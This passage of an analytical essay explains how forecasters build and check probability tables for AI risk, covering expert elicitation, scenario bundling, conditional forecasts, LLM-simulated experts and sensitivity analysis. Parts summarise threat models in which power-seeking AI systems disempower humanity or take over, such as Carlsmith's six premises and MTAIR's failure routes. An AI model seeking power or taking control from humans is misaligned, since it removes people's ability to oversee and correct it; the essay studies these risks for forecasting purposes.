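| cautious | fast | fast |
| fast | fast | cautious |

C also has an even chance of going fast, and knowing one actor's choice doesn't help predict either of the others. An expert would correctly report that all three pairs are independent. But anyone who knows two of the choices can work out the third with certainty.

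Now suppose C goes fast exactly when the governments make the same choice. All three actors then go fast 25% of the time, instead of never as before. If the three choices are fully independent, all three go fast 12.5% of the time. Questions about pairs can't distinguish these three cases, because every answer about a pair is the same in all of them.

The overall accident risk is less sensitive, at 13.5% in the first case, 14.4% with full independence and 15.3% in the second case. Once the pairs are fixed, the three-way pattern can change the overall risk only through the extra risk when all three go fast, which is seven percentage points in the running example. If that extra risk were 50 points, the same judgements about pairs would allow the overall risk to vary by more than 12 points. Pairwise methods are reasonably safe for estimating an average when experts see little three-way interaction,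 but not for estimating the probability of a particular row.

Morphological analysis also misses conflicts that appear only when three or more factors are combined. Suppose there are enough advanced chips for any two of the actors to run a fast programme, but not for all three. Each pair of fast programmes can coexist, so a check of pairs keeps the impossible row in which all three are fast. The analyst can add a question about all three together, or add chip supply as a factor.

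### Scenario planning for AI

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a 2024 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes scenario planning as a complement to forecasting for existential risks from AI. It argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions, so researchers should also test strategies against a range of futures. The group's later research agenda, *AI Clarity*, singles out scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within a decade, because society would have little time to prepare. Another way to shorten the list of combinations, then, is to keep the rows that would be hardest to handle, whether or not they are the most likely.

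Notes on the post by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, mention other ways to narrow the combinations, such as examining each factor separately or concentrating on clusters of related factors. Kilian and colleagues took the second approach with the help of experts and arrived at four scenarios. In the LessWrong discussion of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, one view was that scenarios built from expert forecasts can predict only as well as those forecasts. The opposing view was that clusters might be more accurate, particularly when the experts disagree about underlying variables.

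The opposing view is right in at least some cases. Suppose half the experts give each of two governments a 90% chance of going fast, and the other half give each a 10% chance. Averaging the answers gives each government a 50% chance, and treating those averages as independent gives a 25% chance that both go fast. Keeping the two groups separate gives (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 41%. Clustering the experts preserves the link between the governments' choices, though it can't correct an error that all the experts share.

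### Plans that bundle several actors

Some AI strategists shorten the list further by giving a single label to a whole set of choices. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict it. The label covers both governments acting, so it doesn't show how much of the delay would remain if only one of them did.

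"Plan C" covers a less cooperative world. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Competitors would overtake it within one to 12 months. The plan could also apply if the US government were willing to regulate AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China. The distillation says that even if the company follows the plan, the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own.

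These assumptions combine one company's attitude, its rivals' speed and possibly a government's policy. The range of leads alone covers very different situations. If a company stops for three months while its rivals continue, a 12-month lead shrinks to nine months, but a company with a one-month lead ends up two months behind. A single risk estimate for Plan C would average over such cases, with weights that readers can't see. As with the two scenarios in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, nobody could attribute the difference in risk between Plan A and Plan C to a single actor.

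A bundle may also look like an option that somebody can choose. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, the pursuit of strategic advantage and a global moratorium. One country can pursue an advantage by itself, but it can only propose a moratorium. The paper also argues that a country can move from cooperation to either of the other strategies, but that returning from a race for advantage is far harder because the race undermines international cooperation. The three labels don't show which moves are harder unless the planner adds a second period.

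Labels remain useful for discussion, because few people can keep dozens of rows in mind. A planner can use labels and publish the rows each one covers, with the lowest and highest risk among them. In the running example, "partial restraint" could mean any of the six rows in which some actors are cautious and others fast. Accident risk in these rows ranges from 7% to 20%, and is highest when the developer is cautious and both governments are fast.

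## Where do the numbers come from, and how good are they?

Once every row has a number, a reader can easily find the lowest and highest risk for a label such as "partial restraint". There are no past cases of AI accidents to count, so the numbers come from expert panels, from formulas that fill in many rows from a few judgements and, increasingly, from language models. Very few of these numbers will be tested against actual events.

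### Questioning a panel

An expert who estimates the probabilities in a row usually relies on mental shortcuts that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described. Das explains that the expert recalls similar cases, or imagines how events might unfold if there are none, and rates an outcome as likely if it comes to mind easily. Vivid outcomes can therefore get too high a probability. People also tend to start from whatever figure is in front of them and adjust it, often by too little.

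Structured procedures aim to limit these biases, along with the influence of senior or confident people on everyone else. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation between two rounds. For the row in which governments A and B are fast and developer C is cautious, it would work like this:

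1. A facilitator writes out the question, with the definitions of "fast", "cautious" and "serious accident".
2. Each expert studies it alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies in that range.
3. The experts see each other's answers and discuss why they differ.
4. Each expert gives a second set of answers, again alone.
5. The facilitator combines the second answers, often by averaging them.

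Suppose three experts begin with best guesses of 10%, 20% and 60%. During the discussion, they learn that the third expert was counting minor accidents, and that expert changes the 60% to 25%. The average falls from 30% to about 18%, mostly because the experts clarified the question.

In the Sheffield elicitation framework, the experts judge alone, discuss their reasons, and then agree on one probability distribution, the one a rational and impartial observer would hold after listening to them. This gives the modeller a single answer supported by the experts' reasons. Averaging doesn't require the experts to agree, and the modeller can publish their separate answers next to the average so readers can see any disagreement.

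A second round doubles the number of answers in a questionnaire that may already be too long. In their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol for one of their nine attack models, ransomware against small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. To save work, the researchers didn't ask about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

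They had no true values to compare the answers with, so they used a weaker check, which was whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. Such experts have some reason to be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between distance from the average and width of range, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently took their disagreement with colleagues into account and others hardly did. Even a high correlation would not rule out the whole group being wrong.

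Some experts also made obvious mistakes. One estimated a quantity with AI assistance at a third of its stated level without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability. Software could flag such errors while the expert is still answering.

Combining the answers takes some care too. Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to report the value they think most likely, which can be far from the average of what they expect. One of the formulas they use to convert between the two is

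mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If an expert thinks AI will multiply the number of attacks by somewhere between 1 and 15, and most likely by 2, the mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 15) / 6 = 4. Multiplying the "most likely" values along a chain of such estimates would understate the expected damage.

They also take all the answers for each simulated attack from the same expert. Someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step probably expects it to help with the others, and mixing answers from several experts would lose that correlation.

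### A few judged rows for the whole table

Das reduces the work for experts by asking them only about rows they can easily picture. In his small-company example, an expert who thinks that morale, training and management are usually at the same level needs to judge only five of the 125 rows, from "all very low" to "all very high". The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every other row is then a weighted average of the judged ones.

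Take the strange row in which morale is very high while training and management are very low, and suppose morale has a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. The probability of very low efficiency is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.25 × 80% = 40.25%. The whole row comes out as follows:

| Efficiency | Judged: all very high | Judged: all very low | Calculated: only morale very high |
|---|---|---|---|
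| very low | 0.5% | 80% | 40.25% |
| low | 1.5% | 15% | 8.25% |
| average | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| high | 15% | 1.5% | 8.25% |
| very high | 80% | 0.5% | 40.25% |

A full table needs 125 × 4 = 500 free probabilities, while this method needs 20, plus two free weights. If the parents' levels don't match up neatly, the expert has to judge up to 15 rows, one for each level of each parent.

In the last column, the company has only a 3% chance of being average and will almost certainly be either very good or very bad. Das regards these two peaks as a reasonable picture of a confusing situation, but an expert's confusion about a company is no reason to expect it to be at one extreme or the other.

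Ranked nodes, which Fenton, Neil and Caballero proposed in 2007, give a very different result. The modeller places the levels of each variable on a scale from 0 to 1, where "very low" covers 0 to 0.2 and has a midpoint of 0.1. The child variable gets a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, whose centre is a weighted average of the parents' positions. In the company example, the centre is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of average efficiency is about 68%, compared with 3% under the weighted sum with the same weights.

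The modeller can also replace the average with a function that gives more weight to the lowest or highest parent. This lets ranked nodes represent some interactions, for example when very poor management is enough to ruin a well-trained company. The method requires variables with a natural order, and the expert has to choose the function and the spread.

A weighted sum can't represent interactions in this sense. In the running example, suppose an expert judges only the rows where everyone is cautious (2%) and everyone is fast (35%), and gives each government a weight of 0.3 and C a weight of 0.4. A government that goes fast then adds 0.3 × 33 = 9.9 percentage points of risk, whatever the others do. Das rejects noisy-OR because it assumes that parents act without synergy, but his own formula also adds separate contributions.

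Another option is to judge more rows and interpolate between them. Suppose the expert also judges the three rows in which exactly one actor is fast. With only A fast, the chance of no accident drops from 98% to 93%. That is 28/33 of the way up from the worst row, where it is 65%. For the row with both governments fast, the modeller applies this fraction twice: 65% + 33% × (28/33)² = 88.8%, so the accident risk is 11.2%. The two methods compare as follows:

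| Who is fast | Full table | Weighted sum of two rows | Interpolation from five rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| one government | 7% | 11.9% | 7% |
| C | 12% | 15.2% | 12% |
| one government and C | 16% | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| both governments | 20% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| all three | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Average error over eight rows | | 4.1 points | 1.2 points |

The weighted sum's average error is at least 4.1 points whatever the weights. Interpolation is much more accurate on average, but it puts the risk of a race between the governments at little more than half its real value, the same error that noisy-OR produced. Asking about that row as well would correct this error.

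There is little evidence from real tables. Das says the formula's results can seldom be checked against a table from another source, because such tables rarely exist. He argues instead that the formula imitates how experts would fill in the remaining rows, by starting from the rows they had already judged and adjusting. This is a reason to think the table matches what the expert would have written, but that shortcut can lead to systematic errors. In 2016, Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang compared several methods for building tables from limited judgement, with a focus on human error in industrial plants. They found that the methods differ in how well they handle strong influences and interactions.

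### Finding and entering the numbers

Even a willing expert can get lost in a large table. Wang and Druzdzel describe a network for diagnosing liver disease that needed more than 3,700 numbers, and cite a study in which users of very large spreadsheets drew paper maps to find their way around. Their software shows the table as a tree or a grid. The expert can hide the parts that aren't needed at the moment, reorder the parents, and fill in several identical rows at once.

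To enter a probability, the expert drags the edge of a slice in a pie chart or the end of a bar. The other probabilities, except any that the expert has locked, adjust to keep the total at 100%.

Wang and Druzdzel tested the charts against typing in numbers. Bar graphs were 11% more accurate and 41% faster than typing, and 3% more accurate and 35% faster than pie charts. The only evidence that the folding trees and grids help is a questionnaire in which users said they valued them.

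Two of the software's limits matter for AI tables. Experts can't drag a bar precisely enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, so they have to type in very small risks. New variables start with equal probabilities for every outcome, and the program has no clear way to show which rows an expert has judged, so a reader could mistake an untouched 50% for someone's opinion.

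### Conditional forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has put conditional questions about AI to both experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). One of its projects dealt with choosing the parents, the step before filling in rows. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. They then asked for events that would change that answer a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

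The interviews produced 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One example is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will freeze assets for more than a year, affecting at least 1% of the population, or restrict people's lives in one of several similar ways. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how their estimate of the probability of extinction would change if it happened and if it didn't.

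A question is useful to the extent that its answer is expected to move the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%. Here are two invented events:

| Event | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.8 points |
| Y | 0.1% | 30% | 0.97% | 0.06 points |

Y would be far more alarming, but X is the better question because the forecaster is much more likely to learn something from it. The expected change for X is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 percentage points. As the table also shows, the two conditional risks in any such set of answers must average to 1% when weighted by the probabilities that the event does and doesn't happen.

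McCaslin and colleagues used a related measure, expressed as a percentage of the most anyone could learn from a question. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions.

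The comparison slightly favours the method, because nobody had picked the platform questions to help forecast extinction. It also rests on eight people's very quick judgements about small probabilities. "Informative" here means that forecasters expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters actually do.

The probabilities in their published tree for the expert group combine answers from different experts. Because the experts had answered different sets of questions, the researchers multiplied the group's average extinction risk of 17% by the average relative change for each event. This is a reasonable way to summarize the answers, but the branches may not average back to 17%.

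Publishing such structures lets others reuse them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a reader who disagrees with a forecast could keep its structure and change the probabilities. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to do something similar with the extinction question and four of the indicators.

The 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics by Williams and colleagues filled in table rows directly. Among its experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. For each of thirteen possible AI capabilities, participants estimated how likely an epidemic would be in 2028 if AI had that capability. For two of these scenarios, in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, they also estimated the risk with safeguards. These included a requirement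 to keep the most capable models closed, as well as the jailbreak protections and customer screening described earlier. In both scenarios, the full set of safeguards brought the estimated risk back close to the 0.3% baseline.

The baseline limits what an expert could consistently believe about the rest of the table. Suppose one person held the median views, with a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That person could give AI at most a 20% chance of doing so in time, because 20% × 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. Anyone who thought the capability more likely would have to change one of the other two answers.

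AI had reached that level by April 2025, so people who stood by their conditional answer should have raised their forecast to about 1.5%. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people later that year, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different people answering a slightly different question, so the comparison is an imperfect test, but it suggests that the probability people give for a hypothetical row may not match their forecast once that row describes the real world.

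### What events can and can't score

A forecaster's record normally comes from comparing many forecasts with what happened. In the table for A, B and C, only one of the eight rows will occur, so the other seven judgements can never be tested. Even the row that occurs provides little evidence about the experts' accuracy. If exactly one government goes fast and there is no accident, that outcome favours an expert who gave the row a 7% risk over one who gave it 20%, but only by a factor of 0.93 / 0.80, or about 1.16.

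What researchers can score is some of the links leading up to the outcome. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in 2025 with 153 novices. It randomly gave some of them access to language models as well as the internet, and recorded how many completed three core laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them:

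| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert was between the other two groups. People who knew the laboratory best did worst, perhaps because they underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what later models can do.

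These forecasts greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices at the bench. This is the opposite of the error in the earlier epidemic study, where most participants expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test. An adjustment that corrected one set of forecasts would have made the other worse, so a single correction for expert optimism or pessimism about AI won't work for a table with both kinds of variable.

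Forecasters who did well on the laboratory questions also differed little from the whole group on the number that matters most, the outbreak risk. The 15 most accurate put it at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Yet the middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. When 65 of the participants answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. They also agreed more than before on how the risk would vary with future trial results. They had seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of that agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

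### Language models as experts

Nine experts filled in one of the attack models in the cyber study. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in 2025. They described five imaginary security experts with different skills and had Claude answer as each one. The prompt included the level of risk without AI and a hacking task that the attackers' AI could solve, followed by a series of steps for reaching an estimate and a range. A second round of estimates made little difference, so they used only one round.

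Simulated and human experts both completed the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each half the human experts' estimates, the expected damage is an eighth of theirs. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones, even though the probabilities agreed closely.

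The simulated experts also differed less from each other than people did. The five descriptions may have produced nearly the same expert five times. If so, their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they were told in the prompt that it could solve all the easier ones too. People's answers may have been more consistent because they saw all the tasks side by side, which makes it easy to give steadily rising answers.

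All of these figures measure agreement with nine people whose own estimates nobody has checked against real attacks, so the language model could be more or less accurate than they were. Murray and colleagues had one security expert check the simulated answers for implausible values, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. More capable models have appeared since, but their estimates would also need to be checked against real attacks.

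Estimates can be checked more firmly when a network already has published tables. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the conditional probabilities in 80 published networks, in fields from healthcare to finance, in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. The models' answers were closer to the published tables than random or uniform probabilities were, and could serve as a starting point where data were scarce. However, random and uniform probabilities are weak baselines. The published tables are sometimes experts' judgements, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Such networks also don't usually contain rivals who respond to each other.

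Meyer's AMTAIR project uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks, including the probabilities that the writers state or imply. A successful extraction accurately shows what a writer believes and lets readers compare several writers' assumptions, but it doesn't make those beliefs better founded. If a writer never considered a particular combination of choices, the table row for that combination has to come from another source, and readers should be able to see which rows the software added.

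### Splitting an event into parts

All these methods break a large question into smaller ones, and how they do so affects the answers. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a death in the United States was due to various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities that the general label doesn't bring to mind.

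The same could happen with the accident column. An expert might give 20% for "a serious accident" but 10% each for misuse, loss of control and an ordinary malfunction, which adds up to 30% if the three can't overlap. If a modeller splits the accident into these parts in some rows but not in others, the difference between those rows will partly reflect the wording. The modeller should therefore divide the outcome the same way in every row.

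Leaving out a part has the opposite effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems". People who saw the complete diagram gave that branch 7.8%. Others saw the diagram without three of its main branches. The missing causes now belonged under "other", so that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

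In the running example, the top row's 2% has to cover every cause outside the table. An expert who sees only A, B and C may well set that figure too low. A facilitator can counter this by asking the panel to list causes before showing them the table.

Experts can also misjudge a chain of steps by estimating each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. Suppose an accident requires six things to go wrong in turn, and an expert gives each an 80% chance. The product is 26%. But if the first five have already gone wrong, safety is probably poor in general, so the chance of the sixth may be much higher. If the right figure for each step, given the ones before it, is 95%, the product is 74%.

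Experiments give mixed results on whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compared 1,078 estimates that 280 people made for ten problems, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Decomposition helped when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, but it often made estimates worse for other problems. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found no gain in accuracy or calibration when people used decomposition to estimate probability distributions.

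Those experiments used questions with known answers, and none involved several actors whose choices interact. They suggest that splitting a question helps when people know the parts better than the whole. People may know better whether C will skip outside testing, since somebody familiar with the company can judge that. They are less likely to know better how much extra risk there is when all three actors race, since nobody has experienced that.

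A modeller can ask experts for both the rows and the overall risk. With independent choices, the running example's rows average to 18.8%. If the experts who supplied those rows had said 8% when asked directly for the overall risk, at least one of their answers would be wrong. They could then review the rows, the weights and the overall figure to find the one they trust least.

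## How can a reader see what drives the result?

The rows and weights for governments A and B and developer C combine into an overall accident risk of 18.8%. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell whether it depends mainly on how dangerous a three-way race would be, on how likely the actors are to race, or on an assumption about how their choices are connected. Readers of published models of AI risk, which are much larger than this table, face the same difficulty.

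### Where the actors are in published models

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces what human civilisation could become. The argument has six premises. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
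| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
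| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. With low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith's reasons for the numbers often involve choices by governments and companies, though none of the premises is itself a choice by a particular one. Competition can make a risky system more attractive to deploy, which affects premise 3. The 65% for premise 4 reflects pessimism about international coordination, and premise 5 depends partly on how the world responds to the damage. An agreement between two governments might lower all three numbers, but a reader can't see by how much.

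In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the premises. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would be enough to do that. So would raising premises 3, 4 and 5 to 55%, 75% and 50%. The first change would point to a much harder technical problem, while the second would also mean that people are worse at preventing and containing failures. Someone deciding what to work on would want to know which change explains the new estimate.

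The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project had a much broader scope. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk, and the connections between them. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a post from the project, describes the part of the map that leads to catastrophe.

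On one route, a leading AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition, and either its AI or the people directing it have disastrous goals. On three other routes, nobody gains such an advantage: AI systems may pursue poor substitutes for what people want, AI systems may collectively take power from humans, or people may compete with each other, using AI that does what they ask, until they destroy most of what they value.

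Actors are easier to find in this map. A project can be a company team, a state laboratory or a military, and several projects can form a coalition. "Governing systems" can stop a project from gaining too much power. But that label covers governments, institutions, laws, norms and even other AI systems, so there is no separate variable for what one government does. The map's arrows also don't always stand for causes, so changing one variable may not show the effect of an intervention.

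*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* acknowledges that the map's logic is too binary. The map also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some AI systems are misaligned.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a later MTAIR model that puts numbers on a much smaller diagram. The model is an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in Analytica. Users set a slider for each of the six probabilities, compare their answers with those of researchers who reviewed the argument, and choose how much weight to give to broader considerations, such as the precedent of humans displacing other species. The six probabilities cover the actions of governments and developers without showing them separately. Some reviewers have no result in the model because they were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown, an objection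 that the sliders can't represent.

These estimates are several years old, so they are more useful as examples of how to build a model than as current forecasts. One follow-up, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), matched the premises to a similar list of claims and reviewed the evidence for some of them. It added the precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which Carlsmith had not listed separately.

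### Which numbers move the total?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when an input changes. In a forecast that averages over the rows, a row's influence equals the probability of its combination of choices. With the independent choices used earlier, all three actors go fast with probability 0.252, so adding ten percentage points to the risk in that row raises the overall risk by about 2.5 points. The same change to the row where nobody goes fast, which has probability 0.048, raises the overall risk by about 0.5 points.

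These influences depend on the forecast, even when the table stays the same. If another forecaster gives each government a 20% chance of going fast and C a 30% chance, the row where nobody is fast has a weight of 0.448 and the row where everybody is fast has a weight of 0.012. Changing the probability in the first row by ten points then moves the total by 4.5 points, while the same change in the second moves it by only 0.1. Experts with limited time should therefore check different rows for the two forecasts.

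In a game model, a row can matter even if the actors never reach it. In the first section's game, lowering the risk in the row where both governments are fast changed the prediction, even though that row had zero weight in the original prediction. To test a game model, the analyst therefore has to solve the game again after each change.

A tornado chart shows the influence of several inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a low and a high value, moves it between them while leaving the others alone, and draws a bar from the lowest result to the highest. The longest bar goes at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape. With some invented ranges, the bars for the running example would be:

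| Input | Range tried | Overall risk | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk when all three are fast | 20% to 60% | 15.0% to 25.1% | 10.1 points |
| Chance that A goes fast | 40% to 80% | 16.4% to 21.2% | 4.8 points |
| Chance that C goes fast | 50% to 90% | 16.5% to 21.1% | 4.5 points |
| Risk when only the governments are fast | 10% to 35% | 17.7% to 20.4% | 2.7 points |
| Risk when nobody is fast | 0.5% to 6% | 18.7% to 19.0% | 0.3 points |

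The bar for B would be the same as the bar for A. A bar's length depends on both how much the input matters and how unsure the analyst is about it. If the analyst had tried only 30% to 40% for the top row, its bar would be 2.5 points long and fall below those for the actors' choices. A tornado chart is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the range tried for each input.

A tornado chart also can't show what happens when several inputs are wrong together. Suppose the chances of going fast are 80% for each government and 90% for C, and the risk when all three are fast is 60%. Adding the effects of the four separate changes gives an overall risk of 32.2%. Changing all four inputs at once gives 41.1%, because the most dangerous row becomes both more likely and more dangerous.

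Joint errors like this are quite plausible. An expert who underestimates how competitive one government is may do the same for the other, and may also be too optimistic about what happens in a race. An analyst can check for this by repeatedly drawing all the inputs at random, correlating those that are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### What is it worth finding out?

An input can change the forecast a lot without affecting a decision. If an unknown danger added ten points to every row, the overall risk would rise by ten points, but C's choice would stay the same because the difference in risk between caution and speed would not change.

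The value of information is how much better a decision maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. In the earlier example, C goes fast because caution lowers the risk by only 11.3 points on average, while its drawbacks are as bad as a 12-point increase in risk. If the risk when nobody is fast were 0.5% or 3.5% instead of 2%, caution would still lower the average risk by less than 12 points. C would go fast either way, so learning which figure is right has no value to C.

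Learning what the two governments will do is worth about 1.1 points of accident risk to C. C would switch to caution only if both go fast, which has a probability of 36%. In that case, caution lowers the risk by 15 points and has drawbacks equivalent to 12. The net gain is 3 points, and multiplying it by 0.36 gives about 1.1.

Suppose C doesn't know whether the risk with all three fast is 20% or 50%, and thinks both equally likely. If it is 50%, caution lowers the average risk by 16.7 points and is 4.7 points better than speed. If it is 20%, C should go fast as before. Learning which figure is right is worth half of 4.7, or about 2.4 points. C should therefore value research into how dangerous a full race would be more than advance notice of whether the governments will race.

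McCaslin and colleagues ranked their questions about extinction by how much the answers would change a forecast. This is sensible when nobody has specified a decision, but someone with a particular decision to make should prefer questions whose answers could change that decision.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A modeller who is unsure about a probability can put a range in the table. A credal network is a Bayesian network with ranges, or more generally sets of possible distributions, in place of single probabilities. It gives the lowest and highest results that the ranges allow.

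Suppose the chance of going fast is between 40% and 80% for each government and between 50% and 90% for C, and the risk with all three fast is between 20% and 60%. If the other rows stay the same and the actors choose independently, the overall risk is between 11.2% and 41.1%. The bounds from Salo and colleagues' method covered a different uncertainty, because they kept the risk in each row fixed and let the links between the actors' choices vary.

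Bounds are sometimes enough to settle a decision. With the ranges above, caution by C lowers the average risk by between 3.3 and 28.9 points. If the drawbacks of caution were as bad as two points of risk, C should be cautious whatever the true values are. If they were as bad as 12 points, the right choice would depend on the true values. The bounds also don't show whether values near the top are more likely than values near the bottom, so a reader shouldn't treat the midpoint as a best guess.

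A modeller who is willing to specify more can put a probability distribution on each uncertain probability and sample from it repeatedly, as in adversarial risk analysis. This produces a spread of results, and there has been much confusion about how to summarise it.

### Can the average mislead?

Bates applied this approach to Carlsmith's chain in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, written for an essay contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts, and asked for the probability of each step, conditional on artificial general intelligence being invented. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. Yet Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, and the essay's conclusion is that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

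The argument is that averages mislead when the possible values span several orders of magnitude. A chain gives a low result if any one of its steps is unlikely, so most random combinations of answers give low results. A small example shows the effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others:

| Steps at 90% | Share of draws | Probability of catastrophe |
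|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| one | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| two | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| all three | 12.5% | 72.9% |

The probability of catastrophe is below 1% in half of the draws, but it averages 12.5% over all of them, the same as multiplying three steps of 50%. Most of that average comes from the last line. Someone betting on whether the catastrophe happens should use the 12.5%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this objection to Bates. Spreading out the six inputs around Carlsmith's values lowered its median result from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean. If the steps vary independently, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain each step is. The mean result from independent draws from Bates's survey would therefore be about 18.7%. The 1.6% must come from a summary that gives less weight to the high results, so it isn't the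 probability to use in a bet.

The direction of the effect also depends on how the modeller words the steps. If survival requires three successes instead, each with a probability of 10% or 90%, the median probability of catastrophe rises as the inputs become less certain, so uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous even though the mean again stays the same.

Bates borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. It works well there because they were estimating the probability that the number of detectable civilisations is below one. That probability depends on the low end of the distribution, so uncertainty about the inputs changes the answer.

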